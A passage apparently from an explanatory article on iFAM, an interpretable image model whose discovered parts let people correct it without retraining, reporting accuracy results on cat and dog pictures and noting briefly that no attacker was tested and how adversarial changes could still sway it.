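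The discovered parts also let a person correct the model without retraining it. When Aniraj and colleagues allowed eight parts on the cat and dog pictures, one part mostly marked indoor objects. Hiding that part in every picture raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. The version with four parts reached 88.6%, so the correction recovered only some of the accuracy lost by using too many parts.

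None of these iFAM experiments included an attacker. The second transformer doesn't receive the hidden patches, but the first receives the whole image, so changes to the background can still affect which patches it keeps. An attacker can also alter the object itself, which both transformers receive, and can compute gradients through the same soft mask that supplies them in training.
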